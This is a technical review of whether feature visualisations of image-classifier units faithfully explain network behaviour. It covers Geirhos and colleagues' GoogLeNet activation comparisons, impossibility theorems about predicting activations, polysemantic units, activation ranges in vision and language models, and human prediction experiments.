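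Except in the last few layers, same-category photographs in both ImageNet and NINCO were far more similar to one another than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs. If ordinary unfamiliarity were enough to disrupt the processing, two NINCO photographs of the same category would no longer activate similar units. But same-category similarity did not fall when NINCO photographs were used, and the visualisations did not score much better against the NINCO standard.

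Geirhos and colleagues conclude that simple distribution shifts can't account for the result. Either being off-distribution plays no role, or visualisations are much further from ImageNet than even NINCO is. The experiment doesn't show which is true. The second possibility is plausible because visualisations start as noise and never come to look like photographs, but we would need to measure that distance to be sure.

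The control also has a gap that the researchers don't discuss. They compared visualisations with ImageNet photographs, but compared unfamiliar photographs with others from the same unfamiliar dataset. Suppose a new camera changed GoogLeNet's processing of every cat photograph in the same way. The network would still process the new photographs like one another but might no longer process them like the old ones, and the control would not detect this. Comparing ImageNet-V2 photographs with ImageNet photographs of the same category would be closer to the original test. NINCO can't be used this way because it shares no categories with ImageNet, but drawings of cats could, because they look very different from photographs and still show cats.

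*Feature Accentuation* provides some evidence that how far a visualisation is from photographs affects how networks process it. The method starts from a photograph instead of noise and raises the chosen unit's activation, while penalising changes to the activations in an early layer. The paper tests five strengths of this penalty, with 1,751 images at each. With a moderate penalty, the images' activations correlated highly with those of other photographs in their category. With no penalty, the correlations fell towards those of ordinary visualisations, even though the optimisation still began from a photograph. However, some of the improvement was guaranteed, because the penalty directly keeps early-layer activations close to those of a photograph, and the comparison partly measures those activations.

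The reason the activations differ matters little to someone looking at the picture, but more to someone who wants to improve the method. If they differ because the visualisations are unlike photographs, making them more natural should help.

### What a whole-layer correlation leaves out

The largest layer's 802,816 numbers are 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions, so the correlation compares images position by position. A cat's ear in the top left corner activates different numbers from the same ear in the bottom right. GoogLeNet averages over positions just before its last layer, so the "cat" unit is much less sensitive to where the ear is. Visualisations often scatter fragments over the whole frame, while photographers usually centre their subject, so a visualisation could score lower even if it contained all the right parts.

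Rescaling doesn't remove this problem and can make it worse. Suppose the usual layout of photographs contributes 0.15 to the correlation between any two of them, and belonging to the same category adds another 0.10. Same-category photographs then have a correlation of 0.25 and different-category photographs 0.15. A visualisation with all the category's features but none of the usual layout would have a correlation of 0.10, for a score of (0.10 − 0.15) / (0.25 − 0.15) = −0.5. These numbers are invented and real correlations don't add up so neatly, but a visualisation could score near 0 even when its features are similar to those of the photographs. Using Pearson or cosine doesn't help, since both compare the same position-by-position lists. One could instead average each channel over positions and correlate the averages, which would add little work to the original experiment.

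Backgrounds cause a related difficulty. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) describe a ResNet50 unit that detects ears. One channel in an earlier block responds to the ears and another responds strongly to the background, but only the first matters to the ear unit. They identify it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a unit and estimates how much each earlier activation contributed to its response. A whole-layer correlation gives both channels equal weight. Multiplying each activation by its relevance before comparing images, as Görgün and colleagues do when they optimise their visualisations, would bring the result closer to a comparison of paths, though any errors in the relevance estimates would also affect it.

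A defender of feature visualisation could say that visualisations should differ from photographs. If optimisation isolates what causes a unit to activate, as Olah and colleagues argued, a visualisation of "cat" will leave out the sofa that appears in a photograph of a cat, and so won't activate the units that detect sofas.

I think this objection explains less than it seems to, and a simple model shows why.

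Suppose that a share $s$ of the variation in each photograph's activations is common to its category, the rest is unique to the photograph, and photographs of different categories are unrelated. Two photographs of the same category then have a Pearson correlation of $s$, while an image that contains only the common part has a higher correlation, $\sqrt{s}$, with each of them. If $s$ is 0.36, these correlations are 0.36 and 0.6. An image with only a quarter of the common variation, and nothing else, would still have a correlation of 0.3 with each photograph, and so a score of 0.3 / 0.36, or about 0.83.

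*Feature Accentuation* found something like this in practice. With the right penalty, its images correlated more strongly with photographs of their category than those photographs did with one another, even after the researchers excluded each image's own starting photograph. Same-category similarity is therefore not a true upper limit, although Geirhos and colleagues describe it as one. Leaving out the sofa might lower a score somewhat, but it seems unlikely to produce a score near 0 through two thirds of the network. For that, the visualisation would need to activate many units that photographs of the category don't, or lack things that photographs of all categories share, such as their layout.

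Correlation is also an indirect measure of path. Geirhos and colleagues define a path as ending at one unit, but their calculation includes every unit in a layer, whether or not it affects that one. In a layer of 1,000 units, perhaps only 20 affect the "cat" unit. A visualisation could activate those 20 exactly as photographs of cats do and the other 980 quite differently. The correlation would then be close to 0, although the signal reached the "cat" unit by the same route. Conversely, if two images activated the 980 alike but the 20 differently, the correlation would be high although the routes differed. A more direct test would be to switch off the earlier units that the "cat" unit depends on when the network processes photographs, and see whether the "cat" unit's response to the visualisation also falls.

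The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one Geirhos and colleagues draw. Visualisations of GoogLeNet's categories produce very different overall activity from photographs through most of the network, so they can't be assumed to show the steps by which it recognises a photograph. The experiment doesn't rule out that the pattern in a visualisation plays a part in the unit's response to photographs, or that people can use the visualisation to predict that response, which other researchers have tested directly. The paper's abstract is more cautious than its main text and describes the result as "casting doubt" on the images' ability to explain. In a poster on the work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploring a network and generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them.

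### Newer networks and hidden units

GoogLeNet was about ten years old when the study appeared at a conference in 2024. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. A limited search of work since mid-2024 found no study that repeated the layer-by-layer comparison on a newer network or on hidden units (those between the input and the last layer), though one may exist.

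*VITAL* provides indirect evidence about other networks. Görgün and colleagues made category visualisations with Olah's Fourier method and fed each one back into the network it came from. ResNet50 assigned only 21.3% of its visualisations to the intended category. DenseNet121, another convolutional network, managed 15.5%, and ConvNeXt, a more recent one, 60.1%. Two large vision transformers managed 25.3% and 17.0%. Many visualisations therefore didn't produce the right answer even at the end of the network, where GoogLeNet's visualisations had become more like photographs. However, Görgün and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and the quality of Fourier visualisations depends heavily on settings, so tuning the settings for each network might give better figures.

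They also compared visualisations with photographs of five dog breeds at ResNet50's penultimate layer, using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The photographs formed five clusters, one for each breed, while the Fourier visualisations of all five breeds fell on a single spot away from every photograph. t-SNE shows which points are neighbours more reliably than how far apart groups are, so the size of the gap means little. But the map suggests that the visualisations were more like one another than like photographs of the breeds they were meant to show. If visualisations of all categories share some activity that photographs lack, that could also help to explain the low scores in GoogLeNet.

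Hidden units are harder to test because nobody knows in advance which photographs belong to them. The photographs that activate a hidden unit most could stand in for a category. But for the GoogLeNet unit that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, these photographs would be a mixture. They would probably activate earlier layers differently, so there would be no clear standard for judging the visualisation. It would make sense to group the photographs first and compare the visualisation with each group.

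We also can't assume that the result for output units holds for hidden ones. To visualise a channel in an early layer, the optimiser works through only a few layers and directly raises an activation in that part of the network. The resulting image might therefore match photographs better there than a visualisation of "cat" does, or it might match them worse, since a single channel constrains the image less than a whole category does. Most published visualisations are of hidden units, so this is a serious gap in the evidence.

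### Why a visualisation can pass and still mislead

Geirhos and colleagues describe their comparison as a necessary but not sufficient condition for trusting a visualisation. They liken it to an X-ray. A visible fracture is evidence of a problem, but a clear X-ray doesn't guarantee that a blood test will be normal.

Their example is a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. One of its units responds to grass and ignores cows. Suppose the unit's visualisation shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The network would process this picture much as it processes photographs of cows in meadows, so the picture would pass a test that compares the two. A reader would probably conclude that the unit detects cows, and every training photograph would seem to support this conclusion. The reader would discover the mistake only by showing the network a cow on a beach, which would not activate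 the unit, or a grassy field without cows, which would.

If the unit does not respond to cows, maximising its activation from noise does not favour adding one. The cow is more likely to come from whatever makes the picture realistic, such as a generator that has learned to put cows in meadows or a starting photograph that already contains one. Plain activation maximisation might instead fill the frame with unnatural blades of grass. That picture could easily fail the comparison, although it would give the reader the right idea about the unit.

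Methods designed to produce photograph-like images therefore have an advantage in this test, but their images aren't necessarily better explanations. Görgün and colleagues optimise an image so that its activations match those of real photographs. They noted that this would encourage irrelevant backgrounds for hidden units, so they weight the activations by relevance. *Feature Accentuation*, which also produces photograph-like images, warns that realism doesn't guarantee an effective explanation.

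Photographs that strongly activate a unit also pass the test. Geirhos and colleagues say this is true by definition, because the photographs are natural images. But a photograph of a cow in a meadow still doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the cow or the grass.

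## What a unit's strongest response says about its other responses

Even if the network processed a visualisation exactly as it processes a photograph, the image would show only the unit's strongest response that the optimiser could find. Most photographs produce much weaker responses, which people who use visualisations also want to predict. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for most of the kinds of function they considered, there is no guarantee that a visualisation makes this possible.

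### Predicting a function from its minimum and maximum

They treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image and returns an activation. An image is a list of $d$ colour values between 0 and 1, and they scale activations to lie between 0 and 1 as well. A visualisation then consists of the image with the lowest activation, the image with the highest, and those two activations:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min}, x_{\max}, f_{\min}, f_{\max}).$$

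A decoder $D$ is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction of $f(x)$ for every image $x$. It could be a formula or a person who looks at the two pictures and guesses. In one respect, this model gives the reader better information than they may have in practice, because a real optimiser may stop at a local peak and many published visualisations leave out the minimum.

One decoder ignores the pictures and always guesses the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum. Proposition 1 of the paper states that this guess is never wrong by more than half the unit's range:

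$$\|f - D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The double bars stand for the largest error over all possible images. A visualisation is useful in this sense only if some other decoder does better.

To see why that is difficult, take an "image" with a single colour value $x$, and two units:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ 2x - 1), \qquad g(x) = \min(1,\ 2x).$$

The unit $f$ is one ReLU neuron that stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs to 1. The unit $g$ reaches 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so their visualisations are identical, and any decoder must make the same prediction $p$ for both units at $x = 0.5$. But at that point $f$ is 0 and $g$ is 1. The errors are $p$ and $1 - p$, which add up to 1, so any decoder has an error of at least 0.5 on one of the units, which is no better than guessing 0.5 for both.

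Since $f$ is also 0 at $x = 0.3$, an optimiser could return a different minimum for $f$ than for $g$, and the reader could then tell the units apart. This example and the functions in the paper's own proof both rely on the optimiser breaking ties in the same way for both units. Adding a slight slope removes the problem. The functions $0.99f(x) + 0.01x$ and $0.99g(x) + 0.01x$ each have exactly one minimum and one maximum, in the same places as before, and at $x = 0.5$ they equal 0.005 and 0.995.

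Theorem 1 extends this to whole classes of functions. For every decoder $D$ and every function $f$ in the class, the class contains a function $f'$ with the same visualisation, $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$, for which

$$\|f' - D(\Phi(f'))\|_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, in which the reader only has to decide whether an activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Let $m$ be the midpoint between them, and let $\mathbf{1}$ equal 1 when the condition in its subscript holds and 0 when it doesn't. Unless $f$ is constant, there is again a function $f'$ with the same visualisation for which

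$$\|\mathbf{1}_{f' > m} - \mathbf{1}_{D(\Phi(f')) > m}\|_\infty = 1.$$

So the decoder puts the activation on the wrong side of the midpoint for at least one image. For example, at $x = 0.5$, answering "closer to the maximum" is wrong for $f$, and answering "closer to the minimum" is wrong for $g$.

### Which functions a visualisation determines

Knowing something about the unit besides its visualisation can narrow down its possible functions. Geirhos and colleagues examined increasingly strong assumptions about the unit.

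| What the reader knows about the function | Guaranteed to beat the halfway guess? | Guaranteed to tell which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that minimises average error on some dataset | No | No |
| It is piecewise affine (a different weighted sum of the inputs in each region) | No | No |
| It is monotonic (raising the inputs never lowers the output, or never raises it) | No | No |
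| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | Error of at least a quarter of the range | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate $L$ | Only if $L$ is small | Only if $L$ is small |
| It is affine (one weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes, exactly | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes, exactly | Yes |

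Erhan and colleagues' visualisation of an affine first-layer unit was a picture of its weights, but the result for affine functions here relies on a different constraint on the image. For an image with two colour values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, the units $f = x_1$ and $g = 1 - x_2$ both have a minimum of 0 at $(0, 1)$ and a maximum of 1 at $(1, 0)$, but at $(1, 1)$ $f$ is 1 and $g$ is 0. These extremes are not unique, since $f$, for example, is 0 wherever $x_1$ is 0. The mixtures $0.99x_1 + 0.01(1 - x_2)$ and $0.01x_1 + 0.99(1 - x_2)$ have unique extremes at the same two corners, and at $(1, 1)$ they equal 0.99 and 0.01.

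When the only constraint is that each colour value lies between 0 and 1, the optimiser pushes every value with a positive weight to 1 and every value with a negative weight to 0, so the image shows the sign of each weight but not its size. Fixing the overall magnitude of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did, makes the sizes visible too.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that regularisation could make affine units predictable. At a smooth regularised peak, where activation and penalty balance, a reader who knows the penalty can work out the unit's gradient. An affine function has the same gradient everywhere, so the reader then knows the whole function. Regularisation helps much less with deep units, because their gradient can change whenever a change in the image switches a ReLU on or off.

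Two of the paper's results understate the difficulty. Its proof treats an affine function of two inputs as fully recoverable whenever the minimum is at $(0, 0)$. But $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ both have their minimum there and their maximum at $(1, 1)$, yet they equal 0.9 and 0.1 at $(1, 0)$. For convex functions, the guaranteed error can be raised from a quarter of the range to almost a half. The functions $x$ and $\max(0,\ 100x - 99)$ are both convex and have the same extremes if ties are again broken the same way, but at $x = 0.99$ they equal 0.99 and 0, so any single prediction there is wrong by at least 0.495 for one of them.

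A limit on an activation's rate of change, known as a Lipschitz constant ($L$), is the assumption most relevant to real networks, because engineers can to some extent train for it. If $L = 2$, changing each colour value by at most 0.1 changes the activation by at most 0.2. The impossibility result applies once $L$ is at least twice the difference between the two extreme activations, divided by the largest difference in colour value between the two extreme images. With activations and colour values scaled from 0 to 1, this threshold is at most 2 if some colour value differs by 1 between the two images. Ordinary networks probably have a much higher $L$. If an adversarial attack that changes each colour value by at most 4/255 can move an activation across half its range, $L$ is at least $0.5 \times 255/4$, or about 32.

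### Worst cases and trained networks

All these proofs concern the worst case. The lack of a guarantee might not matter if trained networks rarely contain pairs of units like $f$ and $g$, or if the pairs differ only on images the network will never receive.

This objection is stronger because the theorems measure the largest error over all possible images, and almost all possible images are noise. Two units could share a visualisation, respond identically to every photograph and still give opposite responses to some noise image. Geirhos and colleagues write that other measures of error would lead to the same results up to a constant. This isn't true of functions in general, since a function with one very narrow spike can have a largest error of 1 and an average error close to 0. But their examples don't depend on spikes. Over all values of $x$ from 0 to 1, the units $f$ and $g$ from the one-dimensional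 example differ by 0.5 on average, so every decoder has an average error of at least 0.25 on one of them.

Units with the same visualisation can also respond differently to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues altered a ResNet50 so that all 512 units in one layer had nearly identical visualisations but still responded to photographs as before. They altered the network deliberately, so the result shows that such networks can exist, but not whether ordinary training produces them.

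The theorems cover trained networks only in a loose sense, because Geirhos and colleagues choose the training data in their proof to suit the function they need. They sample images uniformly from all possible images and label each one at random, with a probability equal to the activation they want the network to learn. Image classifiers aren't trained on data like this, and training on photographs might lead to a much narrower set of functions.

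The researchers reply that the counterexamples are simple. A few ReLUs are enough to build them, they belong to large families of similar functions, and gradient descent could easily learn them. This simplicity is a reason to take the counterexamples seriously, but the researchers concede that the training data may make such functions more or less likely. Finding out how likely they are would require understanding which networks training on real data tends to produce, and the researchers leave this as an open problem.

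In experiments, people who have seen a unit's visualisations do better than chance at picking which of two photographs activates it strongly. Geirhos and colleagues see no conflict with their position. They argue that a person's way of interpreting pictures may happen to suit a particular unit, but that for every unit the person interprets correctly, there is a possible unit with the same visualisation that the person would get wrong. In their view, anyone who does better than chance on the first unit would do worse than chance on the second, and nobody yet knows how to tell in advance which one they are looking at.

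The two kinds of unit need not be equally common. If training on photographs produced ten units like $f$ for every one like $g$, a reader who always assumed $f$ would be right about ten units in eleven. Whether visualisations usually mislead therefore depends on how common each kind is in trained networks, which the theorems don't cover.

The theorems apply to dataset examples as well as optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two piecewise affine functions could share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently nearby. By the same reasoning, even a million measured activations would not give certainty about every other image. A random sample of photographs does support a weaker conclusion. If a reader correctly predicts the activation for 900 out of 1,000 photographs drawn at random, the success rate on further photographs from the same source is probably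 between 88% and 92%, whatever function the unit computes. A peak supports no such estimate because it is chosen for being extreme, so inferring other responses from it requires evidence about how trained units behave.

### Testing whether more linear units are easier to interpret

Geirhos and colleagues predicted from their theory that units with simpler functions would be easier for people to interpret. They tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units for which an earlier experiment had measured people's scores on the two-photograph task.

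For each unit, they ran activation maximisation for 512 steps from each of its 20 most activating photographs and measured the angle between the gradients at consecutive steps. For a perfectly linear unit, the angle would be zero. Units with smaller angles in the first few steps tended to have higher interpretability scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 ($p = 0.001$). The correlation weakened as they included later steps.

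The researchers also tried a global measure of linearity, the average distance between the images along the optimisation path and a straight line from the starting photograph to the final image. This measure had no detectable relationship with interpretability ($r = 0.02$, $p = 0.86$). They call the evidence very preliminary.

A correlation of −0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the units' ranks. The researchers also examined many path lengths, and the strongest result came from the shortest ones, so the $p$-value probably overstates the evidence. If the finding holds up, the early steps may matter because they are closest to real photographs. It would then be useful for a unit to behave linearly around natural images, even if it behaves erratically far from them.

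The hypothesis doesn't follow from the theorems, because under their assumptions even a perfectly affine unit with many inputs is unpredictable. But linearity makes a unit easier to predict once a regulariser reveals the sizes of the weights, and real visualisations use regularisers, so the hypothesis is still reasonable.

### Units that respond to several things

Leavitt and Morcos say that visualisations can encourage people to assume that the picture is representative of how the neuron behaves, that the neuron does a clearly separate part of the network's work, and that its behaviour is representative of the whole network. They object that researchers often leave representativeness untested. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up their demand for falsifiable claims, and concludes that methods based on interventions come closer to meeting it, though these have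 their own problems. The claim "This unit detects lipstick" is hard to refute, whereas a single photograph could refute "Photographs without lipstick never bring this unit above half its usual maximum".

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Dreyer and colleagues on ResNet50, in which neuron 1929 of the penultimate layer responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars.

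When a unit responds to two patterns, optimisation can easily hide one of them. For example, a channel might cover the image with a grid of 49 positions and respond to a patch of lipstick with an activation of 10 and to a patch of boar with 9. Lipstick in every position gives a total of 490, and replacing any patch with boar lowers the total by 1. The image with the highest total therefore contains no boar, although boar activates the channel 90% as strongly as lipstick. In a real network the positions overlap, and an optimiser that starts from different noise may settle on a lower local maximum that shows boar. If the channel instead adds up evidence for both patterns at the same position, the optimiser may blend them into a bristly lipstick that no photograph contains.

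A network's design doesn't force each unit to have one meaning. If the layers were purely linear, one could mix a layer's units in new proportions and undo the mixing in the next layer without changing the output. Information would then belong to the layer as a whole, and the individual units would be an arbitrary choice of coordinates. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, nonlinear steps such as ReLU give single units a more definite role, but don't remove polysemantic units, which have several meanings. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, mention two further causes of polysemantic units. A network may need to represent more features than it has units, and even a network with enough units may start training from random weights that place a unit close to several concepts.

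A unit can also have one meaning and several appearances. The 2016 paper *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* gave the example of a "grocery store" unit, which has to respond both to a shopfront seen from the street and to rows of fruit and vegetables indoors. An optimiser may show only one of these, or mix pieces of both at incompatible scales. The paper's solution was to sort the unit's photographs into groups and start a separate optimisation from the average image of each group. Missing one of these appearances is a milder mistake than missing the boars, because the label "grocery store" is still right, but the reader will wrongly expect a weak response to half of the photographs that fit the label.

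### Weak, moderate and extreme activations

A unit's strongest response also doesn't show how much weaker its responses to other images are, so two units could have the same visualisation even if one is much more selective than the other. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) ranked images by how strongly they activated each unit and divided each activation by the unit's maximum. Some units stayed active for almost every image, while others responded to a small group and hardly at all to the rest.

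Most photographs that people describe as strongly activating a unit produce activations far below its peak. Zhou and colleagues show that when strong activations are rare, the images above a chosen threshold tend to lie just above it. Suppose the share of photographs above a given activation falls by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, each time that activation increases by 1. Of the photographs above 5, about 63% are then below 6, and fewer than 1% are above 10. If an optimised image reaches 20, it is evidence about a level of activation that photographs almost never reach.

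La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found that a neuron in an image classifier can respond to different concepts at different activation levels, so a weaker activation is not always a less clear example of whatever activates the neuron most strongly. Earlier methods had labelled a neuron using only the top 0.5% of its activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided all of a neuron's non-zero activations into ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of concepts, such as "(cat and white) or dog", whose locations in the photographs best matched where the neuron was active at that level.

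The best description changed with the activation range. The lowest activations were often "unspecialised", meaning that many neurons shared the same labels, which combined colours and backgrounds, such as "sky or blue". The researchers describe a "progressive specialisation" as activations rise. A visualisation shows the specialised end of this scale, so it may make a unit seem more selective than it is for most of the photographs it responds to.

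Looking only at a unit's strongest activations misses a good deal of what affects the network's decision. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), La Rosa's thesis, tested the effect of weaker activations by masking one range of activations at a time in the last layer before the classification step. Masking the lower ranges changed the network's predictions about as much as masking the narrow top range. The ranges don't contain equal numbers of activations, so a single weak activation may still count for less than a strong one.

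These verbal labels are rough, even for strong activations. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, applied the method to 512 neurons in a ResNet18 that classifies scenes, with five activation ranges per neuron and up to three concepts per label. With human annotations, the best label for the lowest range covered 35% of the places where the neuron was active at that level. The best label for the highest range covered only 18%, so most of the strongest activity fell outside it. This difference doesn't mean that strong activations are less meaningful, since a label such as "sky" covers a large part of many photographs and will overlap with a lot of activity by chance.

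Haider and colleagues more recently made the same kind of measurement in language models, using texts instead of photographs. They sorted news articles into four topics and recorded how strongly each topic activated individual neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and other models. For the neurons that responded most to a topic, the activations for each topic formed a bell curve with a different centre. One neuron was mainly associated with science and technology. Articles near the middle of its range were about microprocessors, while those near the top mixed technology with business, such as subscription prices for wireless internet. Someone who read only the top articles might have misidentified the neuron's topic.

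These examples are a few texts per neuron, picked to illustrate the pattern, and some neurons' topic curves overlapped completely. Unlike ReLU units, the neurons can also take negative values, so their highest activation has no special status. The researchers' intervention is stronger evidence. Suppressing a neuron only within the range associated with one topic did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other topics than switching the whole neuron off. Any smaller intervention would be expected to do somewhat less damage, but they report that this one still suppressed the intended topic effectively.

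*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) also divided neurons' activations into segments by strength. Texts were more alike in meaning in the segments with stronger activations, but a neuron's meanings overlapped across segments. This fits the progressive specialisation in image classifiers better than it fits the idea that each concept occupies a separate band.

Sparse autoencoder features are meant to have one meaning each, so their strongest activations should be better guides to their weaker ones. The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), a language model described each feature after reading 40 texts, four from each tenth of the feature's range of activations. The researchers measured how accurately the description applied to texts at different activation levels. Accuracy fell less at low activations for transcoders,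 which learn to predict a layer's output from its input, than for sparse autoencoders. The paper interprets this as a sign that transcoder features probably keep one meaning over more of their range. By the same reasoning, the weaker activations of a sparse autoencoder feature are more likely to mean something that its description leaves out.

A feature can also fail to activate when its strongest examples suggest that it should. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studied autoencoders that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each input and set the rest to zero. A feature may look coherent on its top texts and still drop out when a text is paraphrased. This can happen even if its score barely changes, because a small rise in another feature's score is enough to remove a feature close to the cutoff. Not every dropout is a fault, since some features respond to particular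 words, which a paraphrase changes. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* describes a related problem called feature absorption. A feature for words that start with the letter L may not activate on "lion" because the autoencoder has a separate feature for that word. "Lion" would then be absent from the L feature's strongest examples, however many were collected.

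## How well people predict responses to photographs from synthetic images

The theorems show that a visualisation can mislead, but only experiments can show how often visualisations of trained units do so. In the most direct experiments, people study a unit's reference images and then predict how the unit responds to photographs they haven't seen. With visualisations as the reference images, participants on average score above the 50% expected from guessing, whereas they would score below it if visualisations generally misled people. They usually score higher still when the reference images are real photographs.

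### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran the two-photograph test on channels from the intermediate layers of GoogLeNet. The references for each channel were nine images that activated it strongly and nine that produced very low activations. The two new photographs came from the same extremes. The researchers made the synthetic references with Olah's method and took the natural ones from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

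Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in experiment I, which covered 45 channels. Without reference images they scored close to 50%, so they could tell little from the two photographs alone. Experiment II had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and varied the number of reference images. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* later repeated the main comparison online with nine of the channels. The ranges in the table extend two standard errors either side of the average.

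| Experiment | Participants | Synthetic references | Natural references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I, nine images for each extreme | 10 | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Experiment II, nine images for each extreme | 23 | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Experiment II, one strongly activating image | 23 | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Online repetition, nine images for each extreme | 130 per condition | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

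Accuracy with synthetic references varied much more between experiments than accuracy with natural ones. Lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the drop from 82% to 72%, because experts and laypeople in experiment II did not differ significantly ($p = 0.44$). Experiment II used mostly different channels, and some channels are much harder than others. The online participants had only two practice trials, and each saw only one kind of reference image.

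Many published figures show only one optimised image per unit, so the accuracy their readers could achieve is closer to the 65% from experiment II than to the 82%. Accuracy rose when participants also saw images with low activations. Several said that these images mattered a lot because they could recognise the weakly activating photograph and choose the other one.

When participants were correct, they were more often very confident with natural references than with synthetic ones, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster. A few found the synthetic images exhausting to interpret. Participants also rated how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of the photographs that activate a channel, on a scale from −100 to +100. The average rating was about neutral, but ratings varied widely between people. Taking part in experiment II significantly raised participants' ratings for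 only one of three channels.

Critics had suspected that published visualisations look clearer than typical ones because researchers choose the best. Olah and colleagues, or Borowski and colleagues themselves, had picked nine of the 45 channels in experiment I as easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on these, but the difference was significant only when a test combined both conditions ($p = 0.035$), not for synthetic references ($p = 0.18$) or natural ones ($p = 0.59$) alone. Choosing easily interpreted examples may therefore exaggerate how informative visualisations are, but probably not by much.

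Participants found channels hard when the references varied a lot or showed nothing they could name. Some references were also ambiguous. For one channel, the strongly activating photograph showed a frog. The synthetic images with high activations contained eyes and earthy colours, but those with low activations contained eyes and shapes like limbs, so the frog could have matched either set. Eight out of ten participants still chose correctly. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised by correct answers and couldn't tell how participants had reached them. A correct choice is therefore weak evidence that the participant could say what the channel responds to.

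### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

The occlusion experiment in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tests whether people also know what in a photograph causes the response. For each of 18 GoogLeNet channels, the researchers took photographs that activate the channel most and covered part of each with a 90 × 90 pixel square, about 16% of the image. They filled the square with the average colour of the pixels underneath. Of all possible positions, they kept the two that left the activation lowest and highest. Participants saw the original photograph with both covered versions and chose the one that activated the channel more.

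The researchers recruited 50 online participants for each of five conditions:

- nine synthetic reference images
- nine natural ones
- a mixture of five natural and four synthetic images
- natural images with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most to the channel
- no reference images

Participants chose correctly in 67 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references, 66–67% with the three other kinds of reference, and 60 ± 3% with no references. All four kinds were significantly better than none, but synthetic references had no significant advantage over the others. Two of the researchers also completed every set of trials and scored only 1–6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness alone does not explain the low scores.

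*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, defines the utility of an explanation as the accuracy of people who have it minus the accuracy of people who don't. By this measure, synthetic references had a utility of about 30 percentage points in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, but only 7 in the occlusion experiment.

Participants could also do fairly well at the occlusion task without knowing anything about the channel. Choosing the version that left the photograph's main object more visible was correct 63 ± 1% of the time, as was choosing the version whose square covered the less varied region, such as blue sky. With a majority vote of three researchers' judgements about the main object, the first rule reached about 70%, slightly above the score with synthetic references. This comparison favours the rule, because the researchers were careful and pooled their judgements,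 while each online participant worked alone.

These results count against the claim that visualisations are especially good at helping people separate causes from things that merely accompany them. If the claim were true, people who had seen visualisations should have predicted the effect of an intervention better than people who had seen photographs, where eyes and faces nearly always appear together. But the results don't show that visualisations mislead people about causes, since participants did better with visualisations than without them.

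The test is also coarse. A square covering 16% of the image can't separate an eye from the rest of a small face. If a unit responds to a texture that fills the frame, it makes little difference where the square goes. Participants tended to do better when the two versions differed more in activation, so some of their errors probably came from pairs with nearly equal activations. The squares did little to disrupt the network. For 97.8% of the photographs, the network's five most probable categories before covering overlapped with the five after.

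### Whether the two-photograph test favours natural references

In the two-photograph test, the natural references and the correct answer come from the same ranked list. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, both came from the top of a list of 50,000 photographs ranked by activation, with the correct photograph between 91st and 110th. Participants might match a photograph to the references by its background, lighting or camera angle without knowing what the channel responds to. They can't do this with a synthetic image, which has no ordinary background or camera angle.

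Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to help people understand how units behave on natural inputs, so it is fair to test them on such inputs. They add that proponents of optimisation had presented its freedom to depart from natural images as an advantage, because it was supposed to show more precisely what a unit responds to. This is a good reply if the question is which images a researcher should look at, but the comparison with photographs may understate how much correct information a visualisation contains.

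The occlusion experiment offers some evidence that natural references help because they resemble the test photographs. Participants there chose between two versions of the same photograph, so its overall similarity to the references couldn't help them, and natural references no longer had an advantage. Online testing doesn't explain this, since natural references had a 19-point advantage when the two-photograph test was repeated online. However, even the best references added only about 7 points in the occlusion task, so a small advantage for either kind could have gone unnoticed.

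Participants probably weren't just recognising object categories. In the occlusion experiment, which used 18 of the channels from Borowski and colleagues' experiment I, few of the natural references had the same category label as the photograph participants were judging. But photographs from different categories can have similar colours or settings.

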